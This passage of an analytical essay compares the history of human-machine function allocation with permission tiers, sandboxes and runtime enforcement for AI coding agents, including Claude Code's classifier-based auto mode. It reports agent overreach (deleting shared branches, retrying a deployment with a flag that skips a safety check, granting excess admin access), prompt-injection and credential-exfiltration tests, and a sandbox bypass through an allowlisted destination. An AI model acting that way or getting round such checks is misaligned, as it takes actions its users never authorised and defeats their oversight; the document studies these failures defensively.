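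Applied to AI agents, the account suggests that short, general schemes will spread but thorough ones won't. That is roughly what has happened so far, since autonomy levels have spread but autonomy certificates haven't. In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, a post on a human factors society's forum, Michael Rayo complains that many software engineers treat levels of automation as "gospel truth". Rayo thinks most AI developers have come to see a level as a goal and a reliable description of performance, when it is only an upper bound on what the machine can do.

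Rayo's complaint also shows why a scheme's popularity is a poor measure of its success. A company can assign an autonomy level to every agent it sells and still decide what each one may do based on what its competitors allow. The level would then describe a decision that someone made for other reasons, much as the Fitts list does.

If designers automate whatever a machine does better, as the Fitts list predicts, a team will tend to drop an approval step once its agent makes fewer mistakes than the approver. This challenges Feng and colleagues' view that developers can hold autonomy down while capability rises. The challenge is strongest for reversible, low-stakes work such as deleting merged branches, where average performance is most of what matters. The Fitts list leaves out responsibility, though, and a company may want a person to approve payments or medical decisions even when the agent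 is more accurate, because somebody has to answer for the result.

### What the defenders of allocation propose

Hancock and Scallen wanted to replace static allocation, in which designers fix the division of work once, with dynamic allocation, in which it changes during operation. A machine might, for example, take over some tasks while an operator is overloaded and return them later. This eases the timing problem because designers no longer have to settle everything before seeing the system at work. A correspondent whose letter appears in Hancock and Scallen's *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (1997) agreed that dynamic allocation was far superior for complex systems, but pointed out that the article hadn't settled who would trigger the change. Letting the machine trigger it gives the machine authority over the operator's job, while leaving it to the operator adds a decision when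 they are already overloaded.

Letting an AI agent choose when to consult its user is a form of dynamic allocation, so the correspondent's question also applies here. In the branch clean-up, the agent would have to recognise that an old unmerged branch might matter to someone before it could hand the decision back to the user.

In 1997 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society held a debate at its annual meeting on whether designers could ever allocate functions rationally. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarised it in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*. Some critics proposed abandoning function allocation altogether. Lintern, in *Work-focused analysis and design*, replies that their criticisms have merit but that their remedies could cripple the discipline. Lintern also argues that specialists who decline to discuss how to divide work between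 people and machines will have little to offer the engineers who must build something.

In 2013 a group of British researchers, including one of the Sheffield psychologists, argued that specialists had treated allocation too narrowly, as a series of decisions about single tasks. They wanted it to become an open and explicit stage early in development, involving the people who commission, pay for, install and use a system as well as its designers. The participants would discuss evidence and risk, work through scenarios of how the system might be used, and revise their decisions as they went.

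This approach has an advantage over the older procedures because the people who control the money would be present and would hear about allocation in terms of risk, which they already have to manage. That might persuade them where a ranking of human and machine abilities did not. But it adds people and meetings to a process that many designers already found too long. It also places the decision early, when there is the least evidence, although scenarios can partly make up for that.

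### Whether using the methods would have helped

These studies don't establish that busy engineers neglected a useful tool, because they don't show that formal allocation helps. None of them compares accidents, errors, costs or output between similar systems designed with and without formal allocation. Price and Pulliam found no successful use of a method across an entire system, so they had no successful case to compare.

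They did observe operators and pilots overriding their automation, and attributed many such cases to poor allocation. This is evidence that bad allocations cause trouble, but not that a formal procedure would have produced better ones, because a panel can also misjudge what operators will accept. Fuld's experience counts somewhat against the methods, although a frustrating design process can still produce a better plant.

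An engineer who skipped a long procedure with no demonstrated benefit may have made a sensible decision. Evidence that engineers skipped formal allocation is enough to support a prediction that AI developers will skip their schemes too. Showing that this would be a loss requires evidence that the schemes prevent harm, and the history of function allocation provides almost none.

The NATO workshop did identify an easier way to find out whether an allocation works. According to Beevis and Essens, it concluded that teams should test their allocation decisions as early as possible, using computer simulations, rapid prototypes or trials with people in the loop. A team could then keep an allocation that had worked in a trial, even if the analysis behind it was crude.

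### From the older record to AI agents

Set out in steps, the pessimists' argument runs as follows:

1. Designers mostly skipped formal allocation methods, even where rules required allocation.
2. They did so because information came late, technology choices came first, the work was heavy and the benefit was invisible.
3. People who build and deploy AI agents face the same conditions.
4. The new schemes ask for about as much work as the old methods did.
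5. Developers will therefore mostly skip the new schemes too.

Military procurement histories, a multinational review and a study of naval designers are good evidence that designers skipped formal allocation, if "formal" means elaborate. But the naval study also found practitioners using the Fitts list, which is short, so the evidence doesn't justify predicting that developers will skip every scheme, even a short one.

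The explanation is less certain, because nobody has tested the causes separately. This matters because the causes don't all apply equally to agents.

The analogy is weakest on timing. Suppose the programmers from the earlier example want to know whether an agent can safely clean up their branches. They can copy the repository, run the agent on the copy in an afternoon and see what it deletes. If they dislike the result, they can change a permission setting in a minute. The years and millions of pounds that Dearden describes have no counterpart here. A software team can also cheaply follow the NATO workshop's recommendation to try an allocation before relying on it. The analogy is stronger where a company has built its staffing around an agent, because switching approvals back on may then require people it no longer employs.

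Prior technology choices are at least as much of a problem for agents as they were for power plants. Many teams will buy an agent and accept its settings, as the developers using AutoGen mostly did. But the consequences may differ, because a programmer who accepts a vendor's default may inherit an approval step that the vendor designed with some care. The programmer then has an autonomy scheme without having done the allocation work.

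Whether the work is lighter depends on how much of it a team attempts. Writing one rule about deletions is quick, but allocating everything an agent might do is harder than it was for a reactor, because a reactor's designers could list its functions and expect them to stay much the same. An agent gets a new function whenever someone types a new request, and a new model can make earlier estimates of what it does well inaccurate. Dayos avoided much of this difficulty only because support tickets are easy to sort into types. Language models might also take over part of the analysis, and Dickerson and colleagues propose using them to improve function allocation methods, but no working tool exists yet.

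The benefits of a scheme should be somewhat easier to see than in 1991, because software can record which actions people rejected, which they later reversed and how long approval took. A team could also compare the errors of an agent that asks for approval with those of one that doesn't. But serious accidents are rare, and a team that has approved five hundred harmless deletions will have noticed the interruptions far more than any protection they gave.

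Only some of the new schemes require as much work as the old methods. An autonomy certificate would be at least as demanding as the nuclear procedure, and the record of the older methods gives good reason to doubt that many developers will volunteer for it. A permission tier may take only a few lines in a settings file, so the effort is closer to that of the Fitts list, which designers did use.

The pessimists' conclusion therefore holds for the demanding schemes but mostly not for the simple ones. The simple ones may still fail later, if a written rule is never built into the software or a user turns off the prompts. The history of function allocation is little help in predicting these later failures, because designers who skipped the allocation never created approval steps that users could turn off.

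## The case that levels of autonomy are the wrong thing to specify

Designers may have a better reason than deadlines for ignoring autonomy levels. Some human factors specialists think that levels misdescribe how people and machines work together, and that a team that assigns one therefore learns little about its system and may misunderstand it. If they are right, it is reasonable for designers not to assign levels.

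These critics disagree about how much else to reject. Some object only to ranking machines on a scale, and still want designers to decide who does what. Others reject that practice, called function allocation, as well. Dropping the scale would leave permission tiers and human checkpoints intact, but dropping function allocation would call them into question.

### The Pentagon's experience with levels

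*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon had asked the task force, which studied drones and other unmanned vehicles, how to use autonomy more aggressively. The task force reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded, and found that the armed services were spending significant time and money on competing definitions of autonomy.

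The task force mainly objected that planners had turned Sheridan's scale into a development roadmap, on which each level is harder to build than the one below and a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. Sheridan had meant the scale to describe how a person and a machine are sharing the work at a given moment. A mission also contains many functions, some of which run at the same time. A drone that steers itself between waypoints while a person searches its video for targets is at two levels at once.

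The roadmap also focuses engineers on the machine rather than the people around it. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. People still handled takeoff and landing, and the task force estimated that automating both could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

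These figures are good evidence that planners overlooked the people in the system, but weak evidence that levels were the cause. The task force did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't, and it also blamed the rush to get drones into combat.

Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three angles. The first is the user's rank, because a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander each need different help. The second is the phase of the mission, since a drone may need close supervision in one phase and little in another. The third is a set of five trade-offs, such as performing very well in expected conditions versus coping with surprises.

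Designers using this framework must still make an "explicit allocation of cognitive functions and responsibilities" between person and computer. The task force complained that designers had often made such decisions implicitly, without examining the consequences, much as Pulliam and colleagues had found in nuclear plants. Its finding therefore doesn't excuse teams from allocation, and following the framework takes considerably more work than choosing a level.

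### Competence and freedom on one scale

A single scale also mixes up two meanings of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Problems arise when the two don't match. A failure of NASA's early Mars rovers would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them, even though the rovers could have done more alone. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its competence justifies.

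People under-rely on a coding agent when they make it always ask before releasing software it could release safely, and they over-trust a poor one when they give it the password to the live system. A single autonomy level can't show either mistake, because each is a mismatch between what the agent can do safely and what it is allowed to do.

This objection mostly does not apply to Feng and colleagues' scheme, whose five user roles grade an agent's freedom and not its capability. Newer schemes separate the two more fully. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades them on different scales, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) has five levels of autonomy and another five of agency. The second paper also treats reversibility as a property of the action, since approving a deletion does not make it easier to undo. But one taxonomy in *Defining AI Agents* still presents the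 levels as a roadmap, with agents reaching higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress.

Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that levels have a consistent order. Suppose one agent asks for permission once in the morning and then releases software freely all day, while another announces every release and waits ten minutes for an objection. It is hard to say which has more autonomy, and deciding would not help a designer.

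### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make a more radical criticism of any method that assigns tasks by comparing people with machines, including the Fitts list. They argue that such methods falsely assume that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which critics call the substitution myth. In practice, automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that someone who buys a household robot stops doing the chore but starts setting goals for the robot and watching its progress.

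The amount of work may not fall either. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement in technology to demand more output at a faster pace. If an agent writes code changes in minutes, a software team may have more of them to review.

Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should worry less about who does what and ask, "How do we make them get along together?" Their premise is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A designer can allocate functions and still expect the remaining jobs to change, and both the nuclear procedure and Parasuraman and colleagues' model already allowed for this.

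The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Woods co-wrote both the 2002 paper and the 2013 article, and the Defense Science Board's task force drew on Woods's earlier work.

Lintern, who wants to keep function allocation, argues that the critics forget human factors is a discipline of analysis and design. Sheridan complained in 2004 that nobody had yet usefully defined cooperation between people and machines. An engineer setting up a coding agent must decide whether its account can change the live system, and an instruction to make the agent a good teammate doesn't settle that.

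Even Sheridan, who co-invented the ten-level scale, doesn't expect a formula to settle which tasks to automate. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his 2018 view that a science of function allocation may be unachievable, and that large systems will remain a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

A middle position is to keep asking who does what, but to consider other questions too. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review that treats allocation as a way to explore the trade-offs between different arrangements. It adds trust, ethics and job design to the things a designer should weigh.

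### Whether levels predict performance

Levels might be worth assigning if they predicted how well people would perform. Many researchers believe they do, largely because of a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do while it worked, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when it failed. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A designer who trusted this finding could choose a level by weighing the everyday gains against the harm from a rare failure.

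In 2018 a journal published a debate about such models. In the opening paper, the engineer David Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflicted and called for more detailed levels, with an account of how people respond to each. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that the concept itself was probably at fault. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. They analysed those four together with their own experiment on nuclear plant operators. The table gives their rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no reliable relationship.

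| Who took part | Performance on the main task | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | Not given |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 | 1 |

The pattern from the student experiments doesn't appear in these five studies. More automation went with worse performance in one study and better performance in another, and the nuclear operators' awareness improved where the lumberjack effect predicts a loss. Studies that differ this much can't establish that levels never matter, but they give designers of complex systems little guidance.

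The nuclear experiment is open to question as well. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the 2014 analysis, which three of them had helped to write. In the experiment, software guided operators through procedures with varying degrees of automation. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, but here a valve in the plant failed to close while the software kept working, so the experiment didn't test that effect. The measure of awareness also covered whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did fit the predicted pattern.

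These are serious flaws, and the one about the valve alone means the experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call its relevance there an open issue. There is no published figure yet for how much worse programmers will handle a failure if their agent moves up a level.

Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for the flight deck and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't fit a single order from low to high automation. The revised policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. A group of oil-drilling engineers spent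 five or six meetings on levels, and when a speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found them useful, nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, adopted six levels of driving automation, though its standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

The airlines are the most important example here because they tried levels in daily operation before giving them up. Designers who skip levels without trying them don't have the same justification. Airlines could also rely on trained pilots to choose well, but a company can't assume that everyone who uses an agent will.

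### One coding session, four functions

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that prints the wrong date on invoices, and to release the fix to customers. The agent reads the relevant files, edits two of them, runs the tests and deploys the new version. The table shows where a sensible arrangement for each function falls on the ten-level scale.

| Function | Arrangement | Level | When it would be wrong |
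|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent reads freely and reports if asked | 8 | A file holds passwords or customers' data |
| Editing | The agent edits, then shows the changes | 7 | The file controls what gets deployed |
| Testing | The agent runs the tests, then reports | 7 | The tests write to the live database |
| Deployment | The agent proposes, then waits for approval | 5 | The target is a private trial copy, so approval wastes time |

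No single level on this scale describes the session. An average of about 7 would be misleading, because it would imply that the agent deploys first and reports afterwards.

Feng and colleagues' level 4, in which an approver leaves the agent alone until it reaches a consequential action, fits this session better. But it would fit equally well if the agent deployed without asking and stopped only before deleting the database. Telling the two arrangements apart requires a list of the actions that need approval, and the label adds little to that list.

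Commercial coding agents already give different functions different amounts of autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network access. Anthropic explains elsewhere that reading files needs no approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It normally lets the agent send changes to the shared repository, but Anthropic has it judge changes separately if they go to a branch whose name marks it for release, and users can add a human checkpoint. Users have to know the rules for each mode, even though the modes look like levels. For example, the mode for accepting edits also approves commands that move or remove files, according to Anthropic's table of modes.

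Setting a level for each function answers the complaint that a system can be at several levels at once. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) tries this for in-car functions, with three possible levels: the system acts with approval, acts unless the user vetoes it, or simply acts. The paper describes each function by eleven traits, including safety risk, urgency, privacy and the chance of embarrassing the user.

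Even then, the last column of the coding table is a problem, because the right level for a function depends on the circumstances. An edit to a file that controls deployment may in effect be a deployment. The right level can also depend on what happened a moment earlier. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its deployment failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skips the check. Auto mode blocked the second attempt, whereas a single level for "deployment" would have treated both attempts alike.

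A team can respond by dividing functions further, for example into deployments to a trial copy and first attempts at a live deployment. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that using many separate hierarchies risks producing descriptions of unique cases instead of general predictions. That is a more serious problem for scientists than for a software team, which needs rules only for its own repository.

Finer divisions do not avoid the substitution myth. If the programmer stops approving every edit and lets the agent edit freely, deployment stays at level 5. But the programmer used to decide whether to deploy after seeing each change, and now has to work out from a summary what the agent did. If the agent also wrote the tests, passing them is weaker evidence that the fix is right. Giving the agent more freedom in editing has made the deployment checkpoint less reliable, even though its level is the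 same. Noticing this requires looking at the session as a whole.

### What the critics would specify instead

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say designers should build two characteristics into a machine from the beginning so that it works well with people. The first is observability, which means that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next. The second is directability, which means that users can easily redirect the machine when they see a need to intervene.

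For the invoice fix, a developer might require the agent to show the changed lines, the tests it ran, any tests it skipped or rewrote, and its next step. The programmer should be able to stop the agent, reject one edit and keep the other, or suggest a different approach without starting again. These requirements would restore much of the deployment checkpoint's usefulness, because the programmer would have the information needed to decide whether to approve.

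Parts of such a specification are easy to check, such as whether a stop button works and whether the agent lists the tests it skipped. It is much harder to decide when an agent is observable enough, since that depends on who is watching and how much time they have. If a developer displays everything, nobody will read the log. Finding the right amount to display takes trials with users, whereas a team can assign a level of autonomy in a minute.

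The fuller methods take even longer. One of them, co-active design, identifies how a person and a machine depend on each other at each point in a job. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, it requires data on what each can do and a planned workflow, followed by studies of people using prototypes. Kaber arranges this and the other proposals from the 2018 debate, including levels, into a sequence with fourteen steps before a system enters service, and notes that some of the methods are still being developed. Designers who did not use the nuclear procedure are unlikely to use this one. Even compulsory procedures can be skipped when the need is urgent. The Defense Science Board had seen this happen with the autonomous systems then in the field, which bypassed formal testing to meet the demands of war.

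Observability and directability also don't determine whether an agent may deploy code on its own. A programmer who can see everything the agent does still can't prevent a bad deployment that takes two seconds. Developers therefore need a list of the actions that require approval and a description of what the approver must see. Writing that list is function allocation, even if the critics use another name for it.

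The case against levels justifies leaving out the level, but not the allocation decisions it is supposed to summarise. A team that never assigns its agent a level but blocks every unapproved deployment has lost very little. Counting agents without an official level would therefore exaggerate how often developers skip those decisions.

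## The case that enforcement in software will succeed where design procedures failed

The nuclear procedure produced a document that depended on engineers to build its decisions into equipment and on operators to work as planned, and nothing in the plant checked whether they did. An agent acts through ordinary software, which can check each action against a rule and block any that break it. Supporters of this approach, called runtime enforcement, think it makes the history of function allocation a poor guide to what will happen with agents.

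Designers skipped the old procedures partly because they had to repeat the work for each project. A rule in an agent's software applies to every later action with almost no extra work, and nobody has to remember it. Someone at another company can also write the rule, so a team can inherit an allocation, as most of the AutoGen developers did.

### The tool call as the point of control

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places its checks at the tool call because all of an agent's outside effects go through it. The call also has a fixed structure, with a named tool and arguments such as a file name or a recipient. A short program can reliably tell whether a message's recipient is on a list, but not whether a page of the model's reasoning is sound.

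*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a policy, defines the check as a function with four inputs and three possible outputs:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

"State" means the relevant facts at that moment, such as whether a branch is merged. A rule that uses state can allow one deletion and require confirmation for another, even when the commands look the same.

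### Rules and sandboxes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users and administrators write allow, ask and deny rules for particular tools or commands. It always applies these rules first, then automatically approves routine actions, and sends whatever is left for further review. Deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. Another mode, for unattended runs, refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt, so the agent never waits for an answer or acts without permission.

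A deny rule is more reliable than an instruction given in conversation. If a programmer types "don't push", Claude Code's automatic reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push, but the restriction can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

Permission rules determine whether an action may start, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it is running. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections, because an agent restricted in only one can use the other to get around the restriction. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, but blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because an agent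 that can't reach much needs less supervision.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is more strictly contained because its users often can't judge a shell command. It runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The user chooses which folders to share with the virtual machine and can make them read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. That last setting is a small example of function allocation that the agent can't override. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside can't leak them.

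Sandboxes take work to maintain. Each new ability needs configuration, and many useful tasks require network access. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so isolation reduced the observability that Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

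### Policy languages for agents

Product settings cover common cases. For more exact rules, researchers have designed small programming languages. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Suppose an agent can transfer money. The trigger is an attempted transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family, and the enforcement is to pause and ask the user. Other enforcements stop the task, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

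The researchers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a household robot in simulation, and a self-driving system. The coding test had 30 requests for each of 25 kinds of risk, and the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs. The rules flagged 333 programs in all, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of these run because they judged them harmless. For the robot, completed hazardous tasks fell to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Loading and checking the rules took about 4 milliseconds, while the coding agent took an average of 25 seconds to finish a task.

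Wang and colleagues wrote those rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test. The results show that the language can express useful rules and that software can apply them with little overhead, but not that a team would think of the right rules before an accident.

Progent leaves people less to write, because a language model reads the user's request and drafts a list of the tool calls that the task needs. The software blocks all other calls. If the agent later needs another tool, the model proposes a change to the list. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the change adds any permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed it.

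Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, with little effect on ordinary tasks. In these tests, the software approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the tight lists that the model drafted. When a person reviewed the initial list and every addition on the first benchmark, no attacks succeeded.

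Both systems mainly judge one call at a time, although harm can come from a series of calls that each look ordinary. *Sapien* (2026) addresses this with policies that describe permitted sequences. A call may go ahead only if the agent's actions so far, plus the new call, could begin a permitted sequence. For example, a team could permit a deletion only after the agent has asked the branch's author and received an answer.

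Such rules depend on good records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested checks on sequences against existing security benchmarks and found that the checks' value depended as much on what the logs recorded as on what the rule language could express. For example, a rule about where data came from can't work if the log doesn't show its origin.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) is the most rigorous version so far. It writes policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proves that the program making each decision follows the formal meaning of the policy. Agents built on five models made at least 33 forbidden calls without it and none with it. In a separate test, it cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%.

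LEANGUARD enforced the same policy that defined a forbidden call, so the zero is less impressive than it sounds. Four of the five models completed more tasks when a refusal named the violated rule and gave a hint than when it did neither. That finding may matter more for whether developers leave such checks on.

Enforcement can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) placed a few short Python checks in front of an agent's actions and found that task success could rise. A wrong change to a database can make the rest of a task impossible, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. The older allocation methods lacked this kind of visible benefit.

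### Claude Code's auto mode

The most fully documented enforcement system in wide use is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) presents it as a response to approval fatigue, since users were accepting nearly every permission request. Anthropic also had a log of its own agents' mistakes. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared repository, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

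Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Tools that can't change anything**, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. **Edits inside the project folder** also run without review, because the team can inspect and reverse them through version control.
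3. **Everything else** goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere on the computer.

The first two tiers handle most of the agent's routine work without sending it to the classifier. In the current version, a few especially sensitive files and commands have separate rules.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning. It is instructed to block when in doubt. If its answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer.

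That material consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes most of what tools return, because hostile instructions tend to arrive there. One drawback is that if an agent cancels a computing job by name, the classifier may lack the information to tell whether the agent looked up the name or guessed it. When Anthropic showed the classifier more, it got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

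The March 2026 test used three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

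In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a general request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as permission for the dangerous step. People can make the same mistake with a request like "clean up old branches", because it's unclear how much the user agreed to.

### What the error rates mean in use

A team can't predict its number of mistakes from the percentages alone, because that number also depends on how often its agent overreaches. Anthropic's results don't include that rate, so the next table uses three assumed rates. Each row covers 10,000 actions and uses the error rates for both stages.

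| Assumed rate of overreach | Overreaching actions caught | Overreaching actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |

At the middle rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would see about 48 blocks, of which 40 would be false alarms. Almost two overreaching actions would still get through each day, compared with ten without the classifier. Many of the missed actions would do little damage. But as agents overreach less often, a growing share of the blocks will be false alarms, and users may conclude that the classifier is useless even though it works as well as before.

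Auto mode reduces this problem. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. The software goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false alarms.

The classifier's second stage reduces false alarms but misses more overreaching actions. On the middle assumption, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 overreaching ones. Adding the second stage would prevent about 810 of those false alarms and let one more overreaching action through. That is a good trade for a coding session on a private copy, but probably a bad one for a live payment system. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

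The 17% figure is also imprecise. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52 actions, and with a random sample of that size, the plausible range for the true rate would be about 9% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

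Anthropic has changed auto mode since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes hard denies, which are actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. It also reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built artificial attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it hadn't merely learned the examples. But these attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result can't replace the 17% figure for an agent that is trying to help and goes too far.

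Inside Anthropic, auto mode has stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. It has also stopped one from shutting down about two thousand groups of running programs, and another from granting full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic selected these cases from its own successes, so they show that the checks catch serious errors in real work, but not how often.

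### Snowflake's permission modes

Snowflake, a data company, uses a similar design for CoCo, its agent for working with code and databases. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes three modes. Default Approvals asks the user before new or risky actions, Bypass Approvals skips almost all approval requests, and Auto sends any non-routine action to a classifier. Auto is still a preview that users must switch on, and it treats reading files, editing the workspace and running read-only database queries as routine.

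After a warning, CoCo prompts the user, whereas Claude Code first blocks the action and lets the agent try something else. CoCo therefore leaves doubtful cases to a person but interrupts the user more often. If CoCo's classifier stops working, the user gets the normal prompt, whereas Claude Code blocks the action if its review server returns no verdict.

CoCo also prompts the user before some actions in every mode, whatever the administrator has set. These include reading the clipboard, which may hold a password, and running code in a live web page. But Auto mode can approve the creation of an automation, a task that keeps running after the chat ends, while the generally looser Bypass mode always prompts the user. Neither mode is more permissive than the other for every action, which is the kind of problem critics of ordered levels describe.

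The mode a user chooses in CoCo applies to every chat and project on the machine. A programmer who turns on Bypass for a harmless batch of edits leaves it on for the next task unless they remember to change it back.

### Classifiers and guarantees

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, doubts that one model can be trusted to police another. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he objected that such protections are "non-deterministic by nature", so the same dangerous action might be blocked once and allowed the next time. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on file access and network connections.

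The vendors largely agree with the premise. Snowflake warns that its auto mode "isn't a security boundary", and Anthropic writes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss. Anthropic had direct evidence from a February 2026 exercise in which a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task. The agent sent out confidential credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request appeared to come from a legitimate user, so a check based on the user's wishes had no basis for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and network connections could have stopped the attack.

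A sandbox isn't enough, however, when the agent needs the live system, as it does to release the new version in the invoice fix. Blocking that access would make the task impossible, and allowing it would let through bad releases as well as good ones. The sensible arrangement is to put whatever the agent never needs out of reach, and to have a person or a classifier judge its other actions.

Fixed limits can also fail. Anthropic describes a case in which an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through a destination that was on its approved list because the product needed it. The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but the rules permitted more than the people who wrote them had realised. The flaw was in a component Anthropic had built itself, not in the widely used isolation software. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praised the company for documenting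 its sandboxes, because it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without detailed documentation.

### Who writes the rules

Pessimists can accept the case for enforcement and still object that someone has to decide what to enforce. The nuclear procedure failed because of the effort it took to write the allocation document, and writing the settings file may take just as much.

Software also applies mistaken rules more consistently. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tools against logical rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing the rules as thoroughly as other software. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic checks, notes that an enforcement layer without judgment will carry out a defective policy exactly as written. For example, a program will keep blocking a harmless payment when an employee who saw the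 problem could question the rule.

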